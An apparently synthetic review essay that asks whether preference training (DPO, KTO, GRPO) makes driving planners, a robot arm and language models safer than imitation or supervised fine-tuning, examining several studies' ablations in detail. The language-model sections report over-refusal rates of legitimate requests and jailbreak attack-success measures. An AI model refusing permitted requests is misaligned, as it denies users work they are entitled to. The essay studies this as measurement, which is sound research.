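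## Does preference training make driving and robot policies safer than imitation alone?

A preference pair can mark a dangerous output as the worse of two. Experiments with cars and robot arms suggest that training on such pairs can make a policy behave more safely, though most of these experiments don't rule out other explanations for the improvement.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a developer trains a policy by imitation, gives a copy of it a further stage of preference training, and finds that the copy collides less often. To conclude that the preferences made it safer, the developer needs a test that meets these conditions:

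- The two policies should start from the same network, sensors and demonstrations, since a difference in any of these could explain the result.
- They should train for equally long. Ten more epochs, or passes through the training data, can improve a policy whatever the loss, so the policy without preference training should spend as many extra epochs on its old loss.
- The measure of safety should differ from the training signal. Training on a scorer's rankings usually raises that scorer's marks, including where the scorer is wrong.
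- The policy should drive among traffic that reacts to it. This requires a closed loop, in which each action changes what the policy sees next. A closed loop is not enough, though, because the other cars in it may still follow a recording.

### Training and testing on the same score

DriveDPO's preference stage starts from the policy its first stage produced, so comparing the policies before and after it shows the effect of preference training. The first stage combines imitation with the simulator's scores in its training target. When Shang and colleagues trained a policy on human trajectories alone, it reached a PDMS of 82.5, against 90.0 for the finished policy. Adding the simulator's scores to the first stage accounted for 6.3 of those 7.5 points, and preference training added the other 1.2.

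That large step came mostly from staying on the road. The preference stage seems to have mattered more for keeping clear of other traffic. Using the simulator's scores had raised the collision score by 0.3 points and the time-to-collision score by 0.7, and the preference stage added another 0.6 and 1.2. It cut the points lost to at-fault collisions by more than a quarter, from 2.1 to 1.5. Progress also rose slightly, so the car did not become safer simply by covering less ground.

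We can't be sure that the preferences caused this, because the finished policy also trained for ten more epochs, and the main text includes no ablation that trains for those epochs on the first-stage loss alone. Policies that used different rules for choosing the rejected trajectory did get equal training, and the best rule beat the simplest by only 0.1 on collisions.

PDMS both ranks the trajectories in training and scores the policy afterwards. The test scenes are new, so the policy has learned something that carries over to unfamiliar streets, but the result can't show whether it handles dangers that PDMS leaves out. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined composite score cannot capture every risk in complex traffic and suggest mining preferences from recorded driving instead.

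DriveDPO also reports one closed-loop test with a different measure, on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in varied towns and weather. A route counts as a success if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation, and a driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. DriveDPO succeeded on 30.62 per cent of routes and had a driving score of 62.02. TCP, the closest of the other planners compared, had 30.00 per cent and 59.90. The difference in success rate amounts to one or two routes, and both planners failed on more than two thirds of the routes.

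The bigger problem is that Shang and colleagues give a single Bench2Drive result for the whole method. Without a result for the first stage alone, we can't tell whether the preference pairs helped, did harm or made no difference. They also don't explain in the main text how they scored trajectories when training for this benchmark.

EMPlan, the planner of Chen and colleagues, learns from a similar signal but uses no pairs. They argue that a pair uses two candidates from a scene and ignores other valid ones. Their planner adjusts 256 anchor trajectories to fit each scene. Its first stage combines imitation with rule-based scores, and an evaluator then gives each trajectory the reward

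R = 0.1·log S + 0.5·log NC + 0.5·log DAC + log((5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12)

where S measures similarity to the human trajectory. To build the training data, they keep the quarter of the trajectories closest to the human's. Those with a reward above −0.6 count as good and those below −1.0 as bad. The ones in between form a reference group.

The second stage uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs no pairs. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio between a trajectory's current probability and its probability under the reference policy, and let z be the average of r over the reference group. Apart from a weight, the loss is

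- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good trajectory
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one.

The loss falls when a good trajectory gains more probability than the reference group does, or when a bad one gains less. Every good or bad trajectory contributes, even if the scene has no other trajectory to pair it with.

Keeping only human-like trajectories serves the same purpose as DriveDPO's closest-to-human rule, and the thresholds leave a similar gap. At 80 per cent of the reference distance, a smooth trajectory that hits a barrier and fails the time-to-collision check scores about −1.04 before the similarity term, so it counts as bad. One that fails only the time-to-collision check scores −0.69. Unless the similarity term subtracts another 0.3, this near miss joins the reference group, which Chen and colleagues describe as safe but suboptimal.

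EMPlan scored 88.3 on PDMS before the second stage. Training with KTO and the old score loss raised this to 89.0, while KTO and a loss on the combined reward raised it to 89.6. Both runs used KTO, so the choice of the other loss accounts for 0.6 of the 1.3-point gain. The remaining 0.7 includes the effect of ten extra epochs. No run used either loss without KTO, so KTO's labels could have contributed most of that 0.7 or very little of it.

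The ablation also gives only total scores, so it is unclear whether the second stage prevented collisions or increased progress. Compared with WoTE, the strongest earlier planner in their table, the finished EMPlan scores the same on time to collision and 0.1 points lower on collisions. It scores 0.7 points higher for staying on the road and 2.3 points higher for progress. Chen and colleagues did not train their planner on pairs, so their claim that pairs waste data is untested. They leave reactive traffic to future work.

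### Preferences from a vision-language model

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), from Waymo and Carnegie Mellon University, used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to choose between trajectories in training. It used human ratings to evaluate the trained policy.

The driving policy had already learned by imitation from a large internal dataset. It was then fine-tuned on 2,037 scenes from a public Waymo dataset and tested on 479 others. In each training scene, the policy produced 12 possible trajectories for the next five seconds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been trained for the task, received recent camera images, a bird's-eye drawing of every trajectory, the car's speed and the route instruction. The prompt instructed it to consider the important objects, their likely movements and the risks before picking one trajectory. That trajectory was then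 paired with each of the other 11 and labelled as the chosen output in every pair.

The frozen reference policy generated the candidates, so the training used one round of the policy's own samples rather than iterative DPO. The training had no safety threshold, so any trajectory that Gemini did not pick became a rejected output, even if it was safe.

For the test, human raters scored three trajectories per scene from 0 to 10. A predicted trajectory's rater score is the score of the rated trajectory it matches within a tolerance. Its displacement error is its average distance from the top-rated trajectory.

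| Fine-tuning | Rater score | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and DPO on human rankings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 |

(Another table in the paper gives the untuned policy an error of 3.20 metres. The 10 per cent reduction in the abstract starts from that figure, and from 3.11 metres it would be under 8 per cent.)

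DPO alone was worse than imitation alone on both measures, and it moved the policy almost 70 centimetres further from the top-rated trajectory. But adding DPO to imitation raised the rater score by 0.32, about twice the gain from DPO alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO works better as an addition to imitation than as a replacement for it.

The larger error is odd, because Gemini's picks had an average error of 2.95 metres, compared with 3.19 for the policy's own most probable trajectories. A policy that learned to produce Gemini's picks should have moved closer to the top-rated trajectory. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs. Probability can therefore move to trajectories that were neither chosen nor rejected, while imitation gives the policy a definite target.

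Some of the benefit may also come from Gemini's understanding of the scene rather than from preference training. In another run, the policy was trained by imitation without DPO, but it received a manoeuvre named by Gemini, such as a left lane change, as an extra input. It reached a rater score of 8.06 and an error of 2.72 metres. Its gain in rater score was two thirds of DPO's, and its error was smaller, but the car would need Gemini's output while driving.

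Training on Gemini's choices produced a rater score 0.15 points higher than training on the human rankings, measured on 479 scenes. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the human rankings are noisy and gave only three pairs per scene, compared with Gemini's 11. They don't estimate how much the score varies between training runs. They also don't report how long each run trained, so it's unclear whether the imitation-only policy was trained for as long.

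This test is better than DriveDPO's main test in one respect, because it uses a separate judge, but it measures preference rather than safety. In the paper's example, a pedestrian has nearly finished crossing the road where there is no marked crossing. The untuned and imitation policies hold back, while the policy with DPO drives on sooner. Raters may well prefer this, and it may be safe, but it isn't evidence of greater caution. The test compares predicted paths with rated ones without simulating what would happen, so it cannot detect a collision.

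### Collisions on a robot arm

In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted collisions directly, both in simulation and on a real robot arm. They used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the arm's next movement. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations with supervised learning, then trained it with iterative DPO, with five attempts at each task in every round.

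The loss applies to whole attempts, so one label affects every movement in an attempt and nobody has to judge each movement separately.

The scorer adds three terms: whether the attempt succeeded, how probable it was under the policy, and how well it did on a set of cost functions. A vision-language model splits a task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it over a plate and putting it down. GPT-4o then writes a cost function for each stage, which can penalise collisions or long paths. Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions of the policy for task completion, efficiency and safety by changing the cost thresholds.

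| Training | Collisions, real robot (%) | Success, real robot (%) | Collisions, simulation (%) | Success, simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3 | 34.6 | 66.5 | 27.5 |
| Preferences for task completion | 38.6 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 42.5 |
| Preferences for efficiency | 58.5 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 38.5 |
| Preferences for safety | 29.8 | 54.3 | 46.0 | 37.0 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the safety version collided 44 per cent less often on the real robot and 31 per cent less often in simulation. The 37 per cent in the paper's abstract is the average of these two reductions.

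Part of this reduction in collisions would probably have happened without any emphasis on safety. Training on preferences for task completion alone reduced the real robot's collision rate from 53.3 to 38.6 per cent, perhaps because an arm that handles objects well knocks into fewer things. It is therefore fairer to compare the safety version with the task-completion version, since both went through preference training and differed in their cost thresholds. The safety version's collision rate was 8.8 percentage points lower on the real robot and 13.5 lower in simulation, but its success rate was also lower, by 4.2 and 5.5 points respectively.

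In one task, the robot had to put a white box into a black pot with an obstacle in between. The policy with only supervised fine-tuning failed. The task-completion version delivered the box but hit the obstacle, while the safety version delivered it without hitting the obstacle.

The robot results are stronger evidence than the driving results because they include collision counts and compare policies with nearly equal training. They also show that preference training doesn't by itself make a policy safer, since the version trained for efficiency collided more often on the real robot than the policy trained only to imitate people.

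But the experiment was small. On the real robot, 75 attempts at 15 tasks left 30 trajectories for the preference data, or about 15 pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't state in the main text how many trials the collision rates are based on. The obstacles were also stationary, whereas other vehicles on the road move.

The safety costs' large influence is also hard to explain from the formula. Success adds 2 to an attempt's score, while the cost term has a weight of 0.01 and, if costs are never negative, adds at most 0.01. Zhang and colleagues report that the weights let all three terms contribute comparably, so the cost term presumably varies by more than that. Otherwise, safety would have decided the ranking only between attempts with nearly equal scores on the other terms.

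The results by round cover grasping and success in simulation but not collisions, so the effect of repeated rounds on collisions is unknown. The average success rate was 43.1 per cent after one round, 44.8 after two and 44.9 after three. Later rounds therefore added little, much as they did in some of the language-model experiments.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation, or beside it

Researchers were adding a second training stage to driving policies before DPO existed. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu, Fu and colleagues proposed a method called BC-SAC. According to Shang and colleagues, it starts from an imitation policy and improves it by reinforcement learning in a simulation built from real driving data. Newer methods by Shang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues keep an auxiliary loss during preference training, and both groups cite that paper as their model for doing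 so.

Reinforcement learning remains an alternative to DPO for improving policies trained by imitation. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles NAVSIM results in which GRPO raised the PDMS of the imitation planner TransFuser from 84.0 to 87.9 and that of ReCogDrive from 86.8 to 89.6. DriveDPO's preference stage added only 1.2 points. This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning works better, because DriveDPO had already learned from PDMS in its first stage, which left less for the second stage to add.

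Lian and colleagues object to any training in sequence. They argue that fine-tuning an imitation policy for a different objective can make it drift from what it learned, and sometimes perform worse than it did before, and that the result still depends on how good the imitation policy was. They also argue that alternating between the two kinds of training doesn't solve this, because both change the same parameters and can pull them in opposite directions.

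Their method, PaIR-Drive, trains two separate branches:

1. The imitation branch learns to reproduce the human trajectory.
2. The reinforcement branch starts from the human trajectory and learns to alter it, for example by moving left or slowing down. Repeated changes produce a tree of alternatives.
3. NAVSIM scores the alternatives, and GRPO makes the better ones more probable.
4. When the car drives, it has no human trajectory to start from. The reinforcement branch alters the imitation branch's plan instead, and a learned reward model picks the final trajectory.

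The branches therefore train in parallel but run one after the other during driving. The reinforcement branch never trains on a particular imitation policy, so a developer can attach it to a new imitation policy without retraining the branch.

| Planner | Collisions (NC) | Staying on the road (DAC) | Progress (EP) | Time to collision (TTC) | Comfort (C) | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, imitation only | 97.7 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 84.0 |
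| TransFuser, then GRPO | 98.0 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 87.9 |
| TransFuser with PaIR-Drive | 99.1 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 93.1 | 89.7 |

PaIR-Drive does considerably better than sequential training on collisions, time to collision and road-keeping, though somewhat worse on comfort. But it also uses a reward model to choose between plans, which sequential GRPO lacks in this comparison. With DiffusionDrive, a stronger imitation planner, adding the reward model alone raised the PDMS from 88.1 to 90.2. The full method scored 91.2, so choosing between plans may account for about two thirds of the gain.

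Lian and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by comparing 90.2 with 94.0. But the 94.0 comes from a best-of-six strategy, and they don't make clear whether the 90.2 does too. If it doesn't, the like-for-like gain from the reinforcement branch is only 1.0 point.

They also gave the reinforcement branch recorded human trajectories to improve. In scenes where the human had scored below 80 on the extended PDMS, compliance with traffic lights rose from 70.4 to 77.5. Pure imitation would tend to copy the human's mistakes, so a second training signal can help even when the policy reproduces its demonstrations perfectly. As with DriveDPO, though, the training reward and the test results came from the same simulator, in which other traffic doesn't react to the car.

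### Repairing failures without creating new ones

A closed-loop experiment in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* gives reason for caution about any fine-tuning aimed at safety. Guan and Li (2026) tested an existing driving policy in 1,708 scenarios based on recorded traffic, and it collided or left the road in 244. They then used reinforcement learning to update all of its parameters to make its actions safer, using training scenarios in which it had driven unsafely.

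They compared this with their own method, which leaves the original policy unchanged and learns a correction to its plans. One network estimates whether the original policy would keep the car safe from its current state. If not, a second network estimates whether the car can still return to a state where the original policy would keep it safe. The correction applies only while this looks possible, and it stops once the car has returned.

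| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios still safe (of 1,464) | Safe overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,464 | 85.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on all parameters | 111 | 871 | 57.5 |
| Corrections only where needed | 117 | 1,451 | 91.8 |

Reinforcement learning fixed 45.5 per cent of the failures, nearly as many as the targeted corrections did, but it also caused failures in 593 scenarios that the original policy had handled safely. In those originally safe scenarios, driving became more efficient on average, but scores for risk, comfort and compliance with traffic rules fell.

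The corrections were active 1.2 per cent of the time in scenarios where the original policy was safe and 39 per cent of the time in the others. Unlike methods that use weights or preference pairs to handle the conflict between imitation and safety, this one keeps the original driving skill and the safety correction in separate parameters and applies the correction depending on the situation.

The reinforcement-learning result may overstate the danger for preference training. DriveDPO and EMPlan use the general training set, not only scenarios where the policy failed, and they keep an auxiliary loss that can preserve what the policy already does well. Guan and Li were also testing a rival to their own method. Their simulation was closed-loop, but in the one case they describe in detail, the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

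Counting avoided and new collisions separately would improve the evidence on preference training. DriveDPO's gain of 0.6 points on collisions corresponds to about 72 fewer at-fault collisions in 12,000 scenes. The policy could have avoided 72 collisions and caused no new ones, or avoided 400 and caused 328. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the policy would have become dangerous in 328 scenes where it used to be safe.

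## Does preference training make language models safer than supervised fine-tuning alone?

Testing a language model for safety takes no traffic simulator. Researchers can send it the same harmful requests before and after preference training and compare the answers. But a paper that reports a safer model may have made any of three comparisons:

- SFT alone against SFT followed by DPO, which shows whether preference training adds safety
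- DPO on the policy's own responses against DPO on responses from elsewhere, which shows where the pairs should come from
- one round of DPO against several, which shows whether repetition helps.

Even if DPO on a model's own responses produces a safer model than DPO on responses from other sources, both models could be less safe than the SFT model they started from. Comparing the two DPO models therefore doesn't settle whether preference training is safer than SFT alone.

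Researchers mostly use two measures of safety. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful requests, often called jailbreaks, that get a harmful answer. These requests typically disguise what the user wants. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures, so they mean little without a measure of helpfulness.

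### DPO after SFT

Human raters found SafeDPO much safer than SFT but less helpful. Because SafeDPO also reorders the labels, this result doesn't show what ordinary DPO adds. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of training on two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. They trained on 50,000 examples, half about safety and half about general helpfulness.

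Their own method, STAIR, teaches a model to reason about a request before answering it:

1. GPT-4o rewrites 20,000 responses as a series of short reasoning steps followed by an answer. If the request is harmful, the steps identify the risk and the answer declines. The model learns from these responses by SFT.
2. The trained model tries out several possible next steps at each point in its reasoning, which produces a tree of partial responses. It then rates the finished answers itself, and each step gets a value based on the answers it led to.
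3. Two alternative steps that follow the same earlier steps form a preference pair, and the model trains on such pairs with DPO.
4. The updated model repeats the search on new prompts, for three rounds in all.

The rating combines safety S and helpfulness H, each between −1 and 1, into one reward:

R = S·H + 2S

S is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones, and H + 2 is always at least 1, so the reward has the same sign as S. For example, detailed harmful instructions with S = −0.8 and H = 0.9 would get a reward of −2.32. A curt refusal with S = 0.9 and H = −0.5 would get 1.35, and a refusal with useful advice, with S = 0.9 and H = 0.3, would get 2.07. Helpfulness therefore raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. This is similar to the layered driving reward, in which progress counted only for safe trajectories.

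The table includes SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and then for safety, and Self-Rewarding, a form of iterative DPO in which the model rates its own responses but doesn't learn STAIR's reasoning. StrongReject scores answers to disguised harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The XSTest column gives the refusal rate for harmful prompts, and AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness.

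| Training | StrongReject, Llama | XSTest, Llama (%) | AlpacaEval, Llama (%) | StrongReject, Qwen | XSTest, Qwen (%) | AlpacaEval, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.41 | 88.0 | 25.6 | 0.38 | 72.5 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.47 | 94.5 | 9.2 | 0.50 | 84.0 | 8.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 86.0 | 15.3 | 0.50 | 69.0 | 11.5 |
| SACPO | 0.73 | 88.5 | 20.4 | 0.56 | 75.0 | 17.0 |
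| Self-Rewarding | 0.46 | 99.0 | 26.4 | 0.51 | 96.0 | 14.7 |
| STAIR, SFT only | 0.65 | 85.5 | 31.2 | 0.74 | 83.5 | 20.3 |
| STAIR, one DPO round | 0.70 | 94.0 | 34.5 | 0.76 | 96.5 | 23.3 |
| STAIR, two DPO rounds | 0.80 | 96.5 | 36.2 | 0.81 | 98.5 | 24.9 |
| STAIR, three DPO rounds | 0.88 | 99.0 | 38.7 | 0.85 | 99.0 | 26.3 |

Ordinary DPO wasn't clearly safer than ordinary SFT. Models trained with DPO did slightly better on disguised requests, but they refused fewer of the plainly harmful ones, and the DPO-trained Qwen refused fewer of these than the original Qwen. Both methods made the models much less helpful. These two rows seem to show SFT and DPO as alternatives, each applied to the original model, so we can't use them to judge what DPO adds after SFT.

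In STAIR, every round of DPO made both models safer and more helpful than they were after SFT. Because each round also added training, Zhang and colleagues compared SFT and DPO using the same number of training examples, with complete responses drawn from one set of search trees. Further SFT lowered Llama's StrongReject score from 0.65 to 0.62, while DPO raised it to 0.67. DPO also scored higher than SFT on XSTest (92.5 against 87.0 per cent) and AlpacaEval (32.9 against 28.1). DPO on pairs of single steps raised the StrongReject score further, to 0.70.

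This is good evidence that the pairs themselves help. But the margin on StrongReject is small, and the test covers only one model. The DPO run also used more text, because each DPO example contains two responses.

Training on demonstrations improved safety more than training on preferences did. For Llama, SFT on the reasoning responses raised the StrongReject score by 0.25, and three rounds of DPO added 0.23. For Qwen, the gains were 0.35 and 0.11. The Self-Rewarding results also indicate that the reasoning was important. Models trained with that method learned to refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests but did no better than ordinary DPO on disguised ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models could not analyse hidden risks.

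### When DPO learns the pairs but the answers stay the same

A small model for Brazilian Portuguese gave the opposite result. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three failed attempts to use DPO to make versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model refuse harmful requests.

The first attempt used pairs from an existing dataset, and the model became over-optimised without becoming safer. The second used pairs built from the model's own behaviour, each matching a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had given. A short run barely changed the DPO loss. After a longer run, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The third attempt used about 28,000 pairs from other published datasets and also had no useful effect.

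A model can succeed on the preference pairs and still fail in use because the DPO loss compares two complete texts that already exist. In the longer run, the chosen response's implicit reward rose by 0.85, which at β = 0.1 means that refusals became about 5,000 times as probable as before.

Even an increase this large may leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If the probability of a refusal's first word rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and the rest of the refusal becomes 500 times as probable after that word, the whole refusal becomes 5,000 times as probable. But the model still starts 99 out of 100 answers with something else. Menezes and colleagues offer this kind of explanation, since the first words of a freely written answer largely determine whether the model complies. They advise never trusting the training figures without looking at real answers.

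Supervised fine-tuning on refusals did work. The final mixture had 1,539 refusals of harmful requests, 280 helpful answers to requests that might seem sensitive, and 1,700 general examples. Before this stage, the second version of the model declined only about 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests. Afterwards, it declined 97.2 per cent of 218 new harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2 per cent of 184 legitimate ones.

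SFT has its own trade-off between safety and helpfulness, which depends on the data mixture. A model trained on an earlier mixture with only about 11 per cent general data refused half of the legitimate requests in a small test. Menezes and colleagues then varied this share from 10 to 60 per cent and kept the other data the same. Wrong refusals fell from 32.4 per cent to 5.9 per cent as the share rose to 50 per cent, then increased to 11.8 per cent. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests until general data reached 40 per cent of the mixture, when it began failing to refuse one or two. With so few requests, the small changes may be noise.

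The experiment doesn't compare SFT and DPO on equal terms, because two of the DPO attempts used the first version of the model and the data differed. A score of 0 out of 16 is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 20 per cent, though that is still far below 97 per cent.

DPO may work only if the model already has some reasonable chance of producing the desired response, because an extremely improbable response needs an enormous increase in probability before the model writes it. Iterative DPO would have an additional problem because it draws its candidates from the policy's own samples. If all the candidates comply with a harmful request, the best of them is still harmful, and choosing it trains the model to comply. Imitation can make refusals likely enough to be sampled before preference training starts.

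### Its own responses, or someone else's

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of preference data using six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only the source of the pairs.

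They tested the models on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got a 5. The averages below give the six models equal weight.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average attack success (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14.3 | 1–29 |
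| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Original dataset with human labels | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| Best and worst from a pool of six similar models | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, own response rejected | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| Larger model's response chosen, own response rejected | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| People's preferred response from the dataset chosen, own response rejected | 56.5 | 31–69 |

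In the rows that mention best and worst responses, a reward model picked them. Using this method on each model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. Results were worst when a response from GPT-4o, a larger model or the human-labelled dataset was automatically used as the chosen response. Another experiment, using 10,000 prompts from a different safety dataset, showed the same general pattern.

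Wang and colleagues believe that the two responses in a preference pair are too easy to tell apart when they come from different sources. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the policy wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also separate the two sets almost perfectly. The policy can reduce its loss on such pairs by making GPT-4o's style more probable and its own less probable, without learning which content is harmful.

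Pairs that the classifier can barely separate aren't ideal either. Across models and datasets, attack success rates were lowest when the chosen and rejected responses differed moderately. In pairs that were hard to separate, the two responses may have differed too little in safety, or the labels may have been inconsistent.

The researchers couldn't identify the features that caused the problem. In one setting with human-preferred responses, the attack success rate was 51 per cent. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses reduced it only to 49 per cent. Removing odd formatting raised it to 60 per cent, and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt raised it to 53 per cent.

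Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. In the three worst rows, nobody checked whether the policy's own response was worse, so even a polite refusal became the rejected output. Training on many such pairs could weaken good behaviour from the SFT stage, whatever the style of the responses.

A fairer test of whose responses are best uses only the rows in which a reward model chose both the preferred and the rejected responses. In those rows, the model's own responses beat the pool of 11 models by about 8 points and the pool of six by about 14. The larger pool included GPT-4o and four large models and did better than the smaller pool, so stronger models' responses are not harmful in themselves.

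The ranking also depends on how harmful answers are identified. Another measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, gives an average attack success rate of 54 per cent for the model's own responses and 36 per cent for the pool of 11, with the pool doing at least as well on every model. This measure is crude because an answer can decline in other words, but the opposite ranking relies on GPT-4o as the only judge. Some differences are also small, such as the gap of three requests out of 100 between own responses and the larger pool for Qwen-2-7B.

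The tables don't include results for the SFT models before DPO, so we can't tell how much safety any of these pairs added. We also don't know how helpful the safety-trained models were. Wang and colleagues found hardly any difference between sources on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they ran those tests on separate models trained on general prompts. The safest models may have refused more harmless requests.

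### Harmful prompts written for one model

A policy's own responses reveal its faults only if the prompts trigger them. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Self-MOA, a loop that searches for new prompts as well as new responses. The paper tests it on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

The experiment began with models whose safety training had been deliberately removed by fine-tuning on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. In each of 15 search rounds, helper models produced and disguised harmful prompts, and the target model answered each several times. Automatic classifiers rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. Once the loop had collected 1,000 preference pairs, the target model was trained on them with a version of MODPO that weighted safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01. Each model was trained this way five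 to eight times.

Safety improved over these stages, though not steadily. Saha and colleagues plot the result of each stage and report the finished models' average changes relative to the models with their safeguards removed and to models trained by MODPO on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs. Positive numbers in the table mean that Self-MOA was safer or more helpful.

| Test prompts | Safety, against no safeguards (%) | Helpfulness, against no safeguards (%) | Safety, against human-labelled pairs (%) | Helpfulness, against human-labelled pairs (%) |
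|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets of harmful or controversial prompts | +41.2 | −9.4 | +17.1 | −6.75 |
| SALAD-Bench, a broad safety benchmark | +35.0 | +0.3 | +12.3 | +7.5 |
| Harmless prompts | – | −4.1 | – | +0.71 |

A developer would want some loss of helpfulness on harmful prompts, because a model can score higher on helpfulness by complying with a harmful request. The 4.1 per cent loss on harmless prompts is a drawback, though a modest one.

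The improvement over a model without safeguards is weak evidence that preference training is safer than SFT, because that model had just learned to give harmful answers. Nobody trained a copy of it on safe demonstrations, which might have repaired it as well. The comparison with human-labelled pairs is more useful, but the two methods differed in their prompts, labels and amount of data, as well as in who wrote the responses.

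Human ratings were less favourable to Self-MOA than the automatic scores. Annotators rated responses to 30 prompts for each model, with one annotator per response, on a scale on which higher was safer:

| Model | No safeguards | Human-labelled pairs | Self-MOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.10 | 2.13 | 3.20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.97 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 2.43 | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.77 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

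Saha and colleagues report that Self-MOA was 7.94 per cent safer on average than training on the human-labelled pairs. Almost all of that difference comes from Gemma-2, on which the human-labelled pairs had almost no effect. Across the other three models, the two methods' safety averages differ by at most 0.02 points. But Self-MOA reached that level with roughly a tenth of the data, and its helpfulness ratings were equal or slightly higher on every model.

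### One round or several

Self-MOA collects new data for every stage, so its progress could come from repeated training, from additional preference pairs, or from both. The same is true of the rising scores in the STAIR table, because STAIR used 10,000 new prompts in each round. STAIR also added disguised harmful prompts only in the second and third rounds, when its StrongReject score rose fastest.

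In a separate experiment on Llama, Zhang and colleagues used the model after supervised fine-tuning to build pairs for the prompts from all three rounds at once, then trained on them in a single round. They also trained for three times as long on the first round's pairs.

| Training after SFT | StrongReject | XSTest (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round's pairs, three times as long | 0.67 | 97.5 | 37.3 |
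| All prompts in one round | 0.73 | 90.0 | 37.0 |
| Three rounds | 0.88 | 99.0 | 38.7 |

Training on all the prompts in one round raised the StrongReject score by 0.08 over SFT. The three separate rounds raised it by 0.23, so almost two thirds of that gain came from resampling from the updated model. For general helpfulness, the single round achieved about three quarters of the three-round gain. Repeated rounds therefore helped more with resisting disguised requests than with ordinary answers, consistent with Rashidinejad and Tian's finding that a single round on all prompts could match three on general quality.

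Safety training plausibly needs fresher samples because a model that has learned to recognise one kind of disguised harmful request will still comply with others, and its next samples show which ones. However, STAIR also rates its own answers, so an improved model may have supplied better labels as well as more relevant responses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Scores on InfoFlow, a test of how well a model handles private information, fell in the later rounds, a drawback that AlpacaEval doesn't show. Llama scored 0.80 after one round and 0.74 after three, while Qwen rose to 0.86 after two rounds and then fell to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues attribute SACPO's much lower InfoFlow score for Llama to refusals of harmless privacy questions. STAIR may have started to cause the same kind of refusals, but the main text doesn't include refusal rates for harmless prompts.

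### When the labels are unreliable

These results all depend on a scorer that can usually recognise the safer response. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied cases where neither the demonstrations nor the comparisons are reliable, as may happen when people supervise models on tasks they find hard themselves.

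The experiments used small models to supervise larger ones, called students. In the safety task, a model with 2 billion parameters wrote demonstrations for a student with 7 billion and also judged which of the student's responses was better. Other tasks covered mathematics and database queries, with students of up to 70 billion parameters. Each student went through supervised fine-tuning and then several rounds of direct preference optimisation on its own fresh samples.

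SFT still worked fairly well, and the students outperformed the small models that had taught them. The DPO rounds that followed improved the students little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. In the mathematics task, Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge with one that was always correct. DPO then worked again, even when the demonstrations were still poor, so the small judge's comparisons were the main cause of the failure.

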